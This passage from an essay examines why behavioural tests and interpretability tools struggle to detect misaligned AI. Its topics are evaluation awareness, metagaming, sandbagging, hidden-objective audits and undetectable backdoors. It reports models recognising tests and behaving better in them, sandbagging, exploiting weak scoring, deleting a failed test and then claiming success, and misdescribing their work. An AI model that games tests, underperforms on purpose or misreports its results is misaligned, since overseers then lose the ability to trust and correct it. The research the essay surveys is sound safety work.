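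These are worst cases again, and most faults are easier to find than a lock's combination. A program that mishandles dates will usually mishandle many of them, so a tester who sees one odd result can try similar inputs. A lock provides no such hints, because entering five of six digits correctly looks the same from outside as entering none correctly. The tester's confidence therefore depends largely on whether anything is likely to have given the system a lock-like fault. Someone may have planted a trigger, as researchers do to test auditors, or training may have produced one by accident.

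Moore also found that one test can destroy the information another would have given. He described a machine with four states and two keys. Pressing the first key makes two of the possible starting states permanently indistinguishable, and pressing the second does the same to a different pair. Someone with two identical copies could press a different key on each. The problem is therefore worse for the astronomers, who have only one probe, than for the company, which can copy its model and restart it as often as it likes.

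### When imitation is cheap

A lock responds the same way whoever presses its keys. Suppose instead that the system being tested has goals, that some of them are bad from the tester's point of view, and that passing would help it achieve them. Economists study a similar problem with job applicants. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence asked when an employer can learn anything about applicants from a qualification they choose to get.

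Suppose an employer pays 100 to people with a certificate and 50 to people without one. For able workers, the effort of earning the certificate is as bad as losing 20, and for less able workers it is as bad as losing 60. The extra 50 in pay is worth the effort only for able workers, so only they get the certificate, and it *separates* the two types. If the effort were only as bad as losing 30 for the less able, everyone would get the certificate and the employer would learn nothing from it, which economists call *pooling*. The certificate is informative only because it takes more effort for less able workers, and making it harder for everyone by the same amount won't necessarily help.

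A bad system that behaves well in a test gives up whatever it would have gained by misbehaving. A simulated bank has no money to steal, so a thief that knows the bank is simulated gives up nothing by leaving the vault alone, and it will do so just as an honest system would. Testing distinguishes the two only if the thief would give up something by holding back or if it believes the bank is real.

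Passing a test of skill is hard to fake. A weak chess player cannot beat a strong one by pretending to be good, so winning is convincing evidence of skill. Losing is not convincing evidence of a lack of skill, because a strong player can lose on purpose. In a test of restraint, a failure is more informative than a pass, because a well-behaved system has little reason to misbehave on purpose, while a badly behaved one may behave well in order to pass.

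The following numbers show how quickly such results stop being useful. Out of 1,000 systems, 900 are good and pass every test. The other 100 are bad. Of these, 20 recognise every test and behave well in it, and 80 recognise none and fail each one half the time. After k passes, the probability that a system is bad is

(0.02 + 0.08 × 0.5^k) / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.5^k).

| Tests passed | Chance that the system is bad | Share of the remaining bad systems that recognise tests |
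|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 33% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 89% |
| 20 | 2.2% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | Almost 100% |

The first five tests account for most of the reduction in the chance that the system is bad, and the next 995 add almost nothing. If no bad system could recognise a test, 20 passes would have cut that chance to about one in 9 million. With recognisers present, it never falls below 20 in 920, because a recogniser is as likely as a good system to pass every test. The tester started out believing that there were 45 good systems for every recogniser, and even a million passes would not change that ratio.

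A different kind of test can still help. Suppose half of the recognisers mistake a new test for real use, and then fail it half the time. The new test catches 5 of the 20 and lowers the chance of a bad system to 1.6 per cent, which no number of the old tests could do.

The chance that a passing system is bad also depends on what the company does with failures. If it discards every system that fails, 20 bad ones are left among 920, or about 2 per cent. If it retrains the 80 failures until they pass, it may turn 60 of them into good systems and teach the other 20 to recognise tests. All 1,000 systems then pass, but 40 of them, or 4 per cent, are bad. The split of 60 and 20 is invented. Nobody knows the real one, and it can't be worked out from the passes, so a system that passes only after retraining gives much less reassurance than one that passed the first time.

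### What a finite test cannot identify

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) generalises this. It uses the term *evaluation awareness* for behaviour that depends on any cue correlated with being tested, even if the cue is inconclusive and the system does not explicitly think about tests.

Let θ be a hypothesis about the system's values, and let π_θ(a | h, z) be the probability that a system with those values takes action a after a history h, given a cue z. A test can produce only a finite set of histories. If another hypothesis, θ′, gives the same policy for every history and cue that can occur in the test, but a different policy elsewhere, then each possible test record has the same probability under both hypotheses. No way of scoring the records can then distinguish θ from θ′ better than chance. Santos-Grueiro calls this *normative indistinguishability*, a case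 of observational equivalence in which the observations are limited to what happens in the test.

The proof is only a few lines long because its assumptions, including that a pair like θ and θ′ exists, nearly imply the conclusion. The proof doesn't require the system to react to cues, since a lock with an untested code meets the same condition. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, not as a universal proof that testing fails. It doesn't apply to an observer who has good reason to exclude θ′, perhaps from knowing how the system came about.

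Evaluation awareness, a system's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes it harder to infer from a passed test how the system will behave elsewhere. Each code tried on a lock rules out one possibility, but if every test contains the same telltale cue, more tests of the same kind don't show how the system behaves when the cue is absent.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that has to cross a bridge over lava on a 10-by-10 grid. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One agent avoids lava in any layout. A second steers by the guardrails and gets lost without them. A third minimises its steps, treats guardrails as a sign of a test, and cuts across the lava's edge when it doesn't see them. All three can pass the test without a mistake, and the rule of three would put their failure rates below 0.3 per cent.

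The test also can't distinguish the second agent, which is merely fragile, from the third, which is strategic. A single layout without guardrails would expose both, if the tester thought to try one. The main difficulty with real systems is knowing which of the many differences between tests and real use the system has picked up on.

### How much a weak cue allows

The same paper sets a limit on how differently a system can behave in tests and in real use. Let I be the information that the cue carries about which of the two is happening, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If tests and real use are equally likely beforehand, the gap V between the system's behaviour in the two settings satisfies

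V ≤ √(2I).

Here V is the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any kind of action, so a system that always misbehaves in real use and never in tests has a V of 1.

A cue that is right 60 per cent of the time carries about 0.02 nats of information, which limits V to 0.2. A system that misbehaves whenever this cue points to real use will do so in 60 per cent of real cases but also in 40 per cent of tests, so the tester will soon catch it. The formula allows a gap of up to about 0.86 for a cue that is right 90 per cent of the time, but a system could achieve at most 0.8 with it.

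This helps testers who can remove most of the cues, but less than it seems to, because a system may be able to combine cues. A majority vote of a hundred independent cues, each right 60 per cent of the time, is right about 98 per cent of the time.

A system also doesn't have to be good at recognising tests in general. It could behave well whenever it might be in a test and misbehave only in a situation that no tester could have staged. Suppose that one real use in a thousand is like this. Because the cue is so rare, it carries less than 0.0004 nats of information about whether the system is being tested. Yet the system would never fail a test, and it could misbehave 1,000 times in a million real uses.

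Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to follow one policy when its input explicitly signalled an evaluation and a different one otherwise. The resulting model, nicknamed Chameleon, complied perfectly when the signals were explicit, but its behaviour diverged when the input only implied that it was being evaluated. The training was ordinary supervised learning with harmless content. This shows that language models with evaluation-dependent behaviour can exist and are easy to make on purpose, but it is not evidence that companies make them by accident.

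One response is to train a model so that it can't easily use the cue. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), Santos-Grueiro penalised open models during training if a simple classifier could detect from their internal activity whether they were in a test. This reduced the unwanted behaviour in three artificial cases (flattering the user, writing insecure code after a trigger, and leaking private data) without measurably reducing the models' usefulness. But the classifier could sometimes still detect the cue after the behaviour had stopped, and in some runs a stronger penalty brought the behaviour back. The method seems to make it harder for a model to learn to behave differently in tests, but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

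### Recognising a test and acting on it

Language models have become better at recognising tests. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which the leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use better than chance, but worse than people could. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from showing almost no evaluation awareness to nearly matching American models within a few months. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote while working on a test that the scenario was probably fictional.

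*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined whether six models internally distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity could separate the two with a score above 0.7, where chance is 0.5. The information is therefore present, but this doesn't show that the models use it. Test prompts may differ from ordinary ones in length or layout, and a model has to register such features to read any prompt.

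A model can start thinking about tests without being trained to do so. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI, examines a stage in the training of o3, a 2025 model. The stage rewarded success at difficult tasks and came before any safety training. Over that stage, the share of safety tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although none of the training tasks were about safety. In tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

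The model also reasoned increasingly about graders, hidden checks and what might earn reward, and this broader habit did spread to tests of ability. The researchers call it *metagaming*, after players in a tabletop game who use knowledge from outside the story. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, which also occurred where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. A more likely explanation is that thinking about how a task is scored often helps the model score well on it.

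Thinking about graders did not make the model behave better. In many of the safety tests, its rate of bad behaviour stayed high or rose while metagaming became more common. The paper also points out that a model could correctly recognise a test and still be wrong about what the test rewards. Knowing that a system recognises a test is therefore a poor basis for predicting its behaviour unless we also know what it thinks the test is for and whether it wants to pass.

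Other studies separate recognising a test from the effects of recognising it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models and found that detecting a test, behaving differently because of it, and being able to control that difference often do not occur together. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models changed their rate of compliance with requests by more than 1 per cent when they seemed to be under observation. It also cites a finding that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

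These results count against the idea that every capable model fakes its behaviour in tests. But an average over 25 models does little to reassure someone who has to rely on one of the five. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it, so when we compare runs where it mentions a test with runs where it doesn't, both groups may include tests it recognised.

Experiments that directly change a model's recognition that it is being tested avoid that problem, and some have found an effect on behaviour. In the FAR.AI discussion *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said that a model acted covertly more often after his team removed its reasoning about being tested. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in an online discussion begun by Ivanov, misaligned behaviour rose moderately when an internal signal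 that distinguished testing from conversation was suppressed. Suppressing random signals had a much smaller effect.

A drop in how often a model talks about tests can be just as hard to interpret. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 had to record measurements that exceeded a permitted limit while under pressure to falsify them. Late in capability training, it falsified them or otherwise misbehaved in 95.2 per cent of runs and metagamed in 54.9 per cent. In the released model, after safety training, the figures were 0.7 and 2.7 per cent. The OpenAI researchers say they cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about graders.

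According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the report for giving almost no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell in which direction to correct the results.

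### Six models that did worse when tested

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in production, meaning real use. In both settings, the models were working on long tasks when they came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six succeeded less often in the evaluations than in comparable real situations. Their evaluation scores would therefore need to be corrected upwards to estimate how they behave in real use, although one might expect a downward correction because a system may behave better when it is watched.

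A test can make a system look worse in more than one way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions have no consequences, much as a safe driver might drive through walls in a video game. Hsu and Arnesen give more weight to another explanation: the models noticed a test but guessed wrongly what it was testing. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

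That is only a correlation, so they also ran an experiment. Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change how often it succeeded. Telling it the correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect one lowered the rate substantially. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a consultancy's account of the work, gives figures for one model, GPT-6.1 Sol. The model succeeded 92 per cent of the time when it was told that the test was about respecting warnings. It succeeded 18 per cent of the time when it was told that the same test was about resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads.

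Suspicion of planted instructions could explain the second figure, because a model looking for them has a reason to treat a genuine warning as one and ignore it. The first figure shows that the model can respect warnings when it knows that this is what matters, much as measuring a single block showed how careful a model could be. Neither figure measures how often the model will respect warnings at work, when nobody has told it what matters.

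The comparison with production is limited because real situations don't come in matched pairs with tests. Hsu and Arnesen therefore had to choose real decisions that depended on a comparable distinction. If the warnings in production are plainer than those in the tests, models will do better in production whether or not they recognise anything. The experiment with stated objectives avoids this weakness because the test stayed the same and only the statement changed.

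The direction of the gap is reassuring about these six models and these decisions, but it does not make the tests conservative in general. If a score depends heavily on what the model thinks the examiner wants, a model that guesses better will score better, however it would behave in actual use. So if one model scores higher than the last, it may only be better at guessing.

### One sentence, two models

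A small experiment from the same month produced the more familiar pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, tested two Anthropic models on a programming task that offered an obvious way to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

| Model | Took the shortcut without the sentence | Took the shortcut with the sentence |
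|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The sentence eliminated about four fifths of Fable 5.2's shortcuts but made little difference to its predecessor. In peralice's earlier experiments, models had often kept cheating even when it was obvious that someone was checking. Fable 5.2 appeared to be the first to change its behaviour when told this.

This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that mentioning an evaluation makes no significant difference, because the sentence also said that the benchmark measured behaviour. That came close to stating the objective, and OpenAI's models also responded when told the objective. Telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a test of programming speed would help to show which part of the sentence mattered.

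The result is tentative, as peralice stresses. The work took a couple of days, and because the runs were expensive, it covered only one task and the one change of wording that had looked most telling before. Choosing a case this way tends to exaggerate an effect. After a reader's comment, peralice withdrew the post's original title, which had called the model paranoid.

Other observations in the same post suggest that the model's good scores may not carry over to ordinary tasks. On a larger set of tasks designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on average and almost never on most tasks, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But when peralice tried it on an ordinary benchmark task with flawed scoring, it exploited the flaw. It also misdescribed some of its solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. In peralice's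 judgement, it lies, overclaims and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and the big improvement is confined to tasks designed to tempt it.

A model could get this pattern of scores without any plan to deceive. If its training punished cheating on tasks that looked like traps, it may have learned to avoid cheating only on such tasks, as the lava agent that steers by guardrails learned to avoid lava only near guardrails. Either way, the trap scores are a poor estimate of how often the model cheats elsewhere. But a strategic model will fail when failing serves its goal, whereas one that depends on the cue will fail more or less at random when the cue is missing.

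### Tests that look like work

Testers can try to make tests less recognisable. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* starts from real conversations that people had with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. It keeps the opening of each conversation and has the new model take over. The people in those conversations really wanted help, so the new model has no invented scenario to detect, and the mix of topics matches real use. This also addresses the rule of three's requirement that tests be representative.

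Such tests may become practically indistinguishable from real use for ordinary conversation, but not when the danger comes from what a system is able to do. A tester can't give an untrusted system control of a real power station to see whether it will cause a blackout. The tester has to simulate the power station or make sure that the system can't do serious harm, and a capable system may notice either. In real use, the system needs real control to be of much use, so testing will differ from use however careful the imitation is, and the difference is greatest where a mistake would do the most harm.

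It is also hard to check whether a system has noticed that it is being tested. Before release, there are no real cases involving the new system, so testers cannot see whether it can tell them apart from tests. They can build an imitation of real use and compare the system's behaviour there with its behaviour in an undisguised test, but the comparison will show no difference if the system recognises both as tests.

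Transluce examined real work instead of tests, so the model had no test to recognise. In one public session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted every test. Severe overselling of this kind appeared in 1.8 per cent of the public sessions, about as often as severe evasion of review. Such figures measure what a tester is trying to predict, though the automated judge can make mistakes. But they are available only after the harm has happened, and Zhang could count only behaviour that left a trace in the transcript. Finding out afterwards is acceptable for a deleted test, which someone can restore, but it doesn't help with a first failure that nobody can undo.

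The company can also leave the system unsure whether real use is a test. A system that can't rule out a test has a reason to behave well in real use too, whatever its goals. Models sometimes have such doubts already. The OpenAI researchers found metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal programming conversations and 0.03 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT's replies, and the model didn't show that it knew it was in real use in any of the confirmed cases. They warn about relying on such doubts. A model that behaves well only because it thinks someone may be watching may stop when it concludes that nobody is, for example in work so confidential that it expects no one to keep a record.

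## How much does looking inside add?

Trying every ten-digit code on a sealed lock would take centuries at one key press a second, but a locksmith who takes off the back can read the code from the parts in minutes. White-box access to a trained network might help in the same way. If a model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, something inside it must register those signs, and a company that has all the parameters could in principle find that part and see what it does.

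But the locksmith knows how locks work, and nobody understands large networks that well. Even a full understanding of a mechanism may not settle what its goal is. Suppose an engineer opens the corridor robot and finds a score of −1 stored for the dock and a circuit that picks the plan with the lowest total. She could describe this as a robot that hates its dock and always chooses what it hates most, or as an ordinary robot whose makers recorded rewards as negative numbers. Both descriptions fit the whole mechanism, so a more detailed wiring diagram would not help her choose between them. It would settle questions that matter more for prediction, such as whether the score belongs to the dock or to square 5.

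### A chip that engineers already understood

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of brain research on a system whose workings were already known, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors connect. A simulation built from that wiring gives the voltage on every wire as the chip starts up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

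Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were needed for only one game. These transistors do small general jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, but a careless researcher might mistake one for a "Donkey Kong transistor".

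Other methods were also misleading. A few transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them was directly involved in setting it. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly showed that the chip's registers, which hold numbers it is working on, affect its accumulator, which holds results. But for Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A search for patterns across all the transistors found the chip's clock, but this explained little about how the chip processes information.

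Engineering students learn a much more useful description, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. None of the methods produced anything like this. The comparison has limits, since the chip only started the games and never played them, and Jonas and Kording used classic methods, not the newest. They also think the removals would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Even with complete data, the methods did not produce the right hypothesis about the chip, but Jonas and Kording observe that an investigator who already had it could have used the data to test it fairly easily.

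Even the student's description doesn't cover barrels or aliens, because the same chip runs all three games and the program in the cartridge determines what counts as winning. Language models are similar, because much of what a model pursues in a conversation comes from the text somebody gives it. An investigator who understood every computation in the network would still have to work out which goals those computations serve in response to which text.

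### Reading activations and changing them

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Most tools for looking inside a model read or alter these numbers.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that works on activations. To build one, a researcher might collect activations from honest and dishonest answers and find a weighted sum of them that is high for one group and low for the other. The probe can then score new answers. It may rely on any difference between the two groups, even one unrelated to honesty, much as the activity of some transistors correlated with brightness without controlling it.

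A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network, trained without labelled examples. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and how to rebuild each activation by adding up a few of them. Researchers look at the texts that make a feature most active and give it a name, such as "AI regulation". The name is their interpretation, and the dictionary may lack the feature they need.

*Steering* means altering a model's activations while it runs. A researcher might take the difference between the model's activations on honest and dishonest prompts and add it to the activations as the model writes. If the output changes as predicted, the researcher has evidence that these activations affect behaviour rather than just correlate with it.

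A newer tool gives its results in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description scores higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the end of a couplet's first line, the description mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked about half the time, and the second line then usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

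The descriptions also contain invented details, such as quoted phrases that appear nowhere in the text. Anyone can catch those by checking the text, but invented claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and check them by other means.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and other researchers at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. According to VentureBeat, three teams received the model's parameters and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. The first three teams found the objective, but the fourth failed despite extensive efforts.

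The successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, and the fourth team had neither, so the game could not show how much white-box access helped on its own. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that interpretability tools had previously helped auditors win this game by letting them trace the model's odd behaviour back to the training data responsible. Someone who downloads a model's parameters without its data can't do this, and neither can astronomers examining a probe.

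Anthropic has since had automated auditors play the game without the training data. The model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, had dozens of habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions, and the auditors had to find the one motive behind them. Auditors with natural language autoencoders succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, while those without them succeeded in under 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. This is better evidence that activations alone can reveal something about a motive. But most attempts still failed, and Anthropic calls this a toy model of misalignment.

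### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Testing tools on one model can't show which ones work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, in four different ways. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

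The researchers trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and the other half on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They trained some only to imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and trained others the same way but also penalised them for confessing.

The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any described the planted behaviour. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 attempts per tool.

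With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model. It had the model continue plain text instead of chatting, starting from many varied openings written by a second model. Two other black-box tools that also used a second model to write openings reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. When the agent had to write the openings itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

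The five white-box tools helped on average with only one of the four groups of models.

| Source of the planted behaviour | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | 6.7 points better |
| Conversations | Imitation only | About the same |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | 3.8 points worse |

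Each group has 14 models, so the gains and losses almost cancel. The last group was the hardest for every kind of tool, and none beat chat alone there by more than 2.1 points.

White-box tools sometimes helped much more than these averages suggest. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. In one version of this model, the agent found the scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an *activation oracle*, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. With a black-box tool, the agent found it in 15. For the model that favoured Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped. Making the model write the user's side of a conversation did help, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

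Sheshadri and colleagues found that extra information could make the investigating agent worse because it often misused its tools or ignored them. In two thirds of the attempts where it could have had the model continue plain text, it never did. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads, so its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. In another case, the model secretly faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder gave the agent a strong clue by showing features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

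As with the chip, the hard part was thinking of the right hypothesis. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the benchmark appeared. The scoring was also generous in that every model had a planted behaviour and the agent had ten guesses, so there was no penalty for wrong accusations.

### Innocent models that look guilty

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did count false accusations. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two performed badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three hid nothing but had distracting habits, such as using many double negatives. A second team had to say which models were sandbagging.

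In the first phase, the investigators had a combined 160 hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that were not sandbagging. Tossing a coin would have got half right on average. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked genuine. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also reacted to the double negatives, and the investigators could not tell which readings to trust.

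In the second phase, the team could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question fully restored the ability of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging, and the team still classified only two models correctly. Taylor and colleagues warn that an ability locked behind a password may be easier to recover than one a model hides for its own reasons.

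Auditors do much better against models that make no effort to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a person working with an automated auditor examined five models using Anthropic's usual methods. Together they caught all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it, and cleared both harmless ones.

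These samples are all small. Taylor's game had only one team of investigators, and their opponents designed the models to defeat them. A company may face an easier problem than this if it is worried about accidents of training, but not necessarily if it is worried about a dishonest supplier.

### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Researchers deliberately gave every model in these games its behaviour, usually by training a finished model a little more on material about that single behaviour. This can leave unusually clear traces. For example, if a model has learned to keep a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active even though nothing in the conversation mentions it.

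Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven methods to plant the same three harmless quirks in models. One quirk was mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the models still differed greatly in how easily white-box tools could find it. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into a normal stage of the model's original training, often produced one of the models whose quirk was hardest to find. The traces were usually fainter still when a new model learned the quirk from the outputs of a model that already had it.

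That suggests published success rates are too optimistic, but planting a behaviour can also make it harder to detect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that this kind of training often damages a model's general abilities. They examined 19 of the quirky models with the *logit lens*, which converts activations partway through the network into the words they make most likely. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more clearly the lens showed its quirk (correlation 0.76). A failure on a damaged model may therefore be weak evidence about undamaged ones, and we can't correct the published success rates by moving them all in one direction.

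A better check uses behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched ordinary conversations for surprising responses and edited the prompts to find their causes. In one case, the model Gemma 3 said in 26 of 30 attempts that a line of code picked a random number from 2 to 9, when it actually picked one from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts. The model had inferred the range from the variable names instead of working through the arithmetic.

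They then gave another AI, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the response. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders did not improve its predictions. These tools didn't help predictors from OpenAI and Google either. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool made no difference.

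The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered. When a secret has been planted, an out-of-place concept is itself the clue, but in the misread code "max" and "min" were plainly visible and nothing was out of place.

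This is the most important recent result on these tools because it removes the artificial feature that many earlier successes shared. But it covers only reading the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues did not allow steering, since altering the model would have come close to running the experiment whose result the AI had to predict. Questions like these can also be answered without looking inside, by editing the prompt. Inspection would be most valuable where no edit can isolate the cause, as when a model may suspect it is being tested without saying so, but in those cases nobody can check whether the tool is right.

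Tools for looking inside can still be useful for suggesting what to check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its natural language autoencoder repeatedly described a user whose first language was Russian, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Karvonen and colleagues reply that Claude could guess this cause, and those in three other published cases, from a description of the behaviour alone. That weakens the claim that the researchers needed the tool to find the cause. But a guess is most useful when it comes near the top of a short list, and the comparison doesn't show how much searching the tool saved.

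### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Better tools will probably find more, but some limits apply to every tool. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company secretly adds a *backdoor*, which lets anyone with a secret key change the program's decision by slightly altering an application. The company could then sell approvals to people who should not get loans.

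Their first theorem concerns black-box access and covers any such classifier. If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor so that no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the altered program and the original differ. ("Efficient" here means that the running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem.)

The second theorem is that, for certain simple kinds of network, no efficient method can distinguish a network with a backdoor from an honestly trained one, even if the investigator has every parameter and all the training data. The proof for one kind assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The proof for another assumes that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network. Cryptographers and computer scientists widely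 believe such assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

These existence theorems rule out a method guaranteed to find every backdoor in every network, but they do not show that any actual language model contains an undetectable one, or that training could produce one by accident. In the second theorem, the trainer has to choose the supposedly random numbers used in training very carefully, so the result is more worrying for a bank with a dishonest supplier than for a company that trained its own model. It is also worrying for astronomers, since the makers of a probe could have had any intentions and any amount of skill.

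*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the theorems to networks with many layers, provided that the first layer is a fixed random one that compresses the input and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The honest and altered networks are so alike statistically that even an investigator with unlimited computing power could do barely better than chance at telling them apart. The holder of the key can take any input and find a very different one that the network treats as nearly the same. The paper also reports a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions, where the backdoor is hidden but people without the key can efficiently do at least as much damage as those with it. Other researchers have extended the white-box result to some language models, but their method relies on cryptography that is far too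 slow to use in practice.

How a backdoor is planted also matters. Many attackers can only *poison* a model, by slipping bad examples into its training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels on the examples. If training on those labels teaches the model which inputs should trigger the backdoor, then a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore can't use labels alone to plant a rule that is easy for the model to learn but infeasible for the defender. But the defender needs examples of triggers, and someone who doesn't know that a backdoor exists is unlikely to have any, so a backdoor planted this way could still go undetected.

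It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) proves that this can work for some tasks, using only the model's inputs and outputs, if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. Taylor's investigators did something similar in practice when they restored hidden abilities in a model they had failed to identify as a sandbagger. Both approaches require some knowledge of what the right answers look like, so they suit an examiner with an answer key but not someone who consults a system because nobody knows the answer.

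## Can you ask it, and would you understand the answer?

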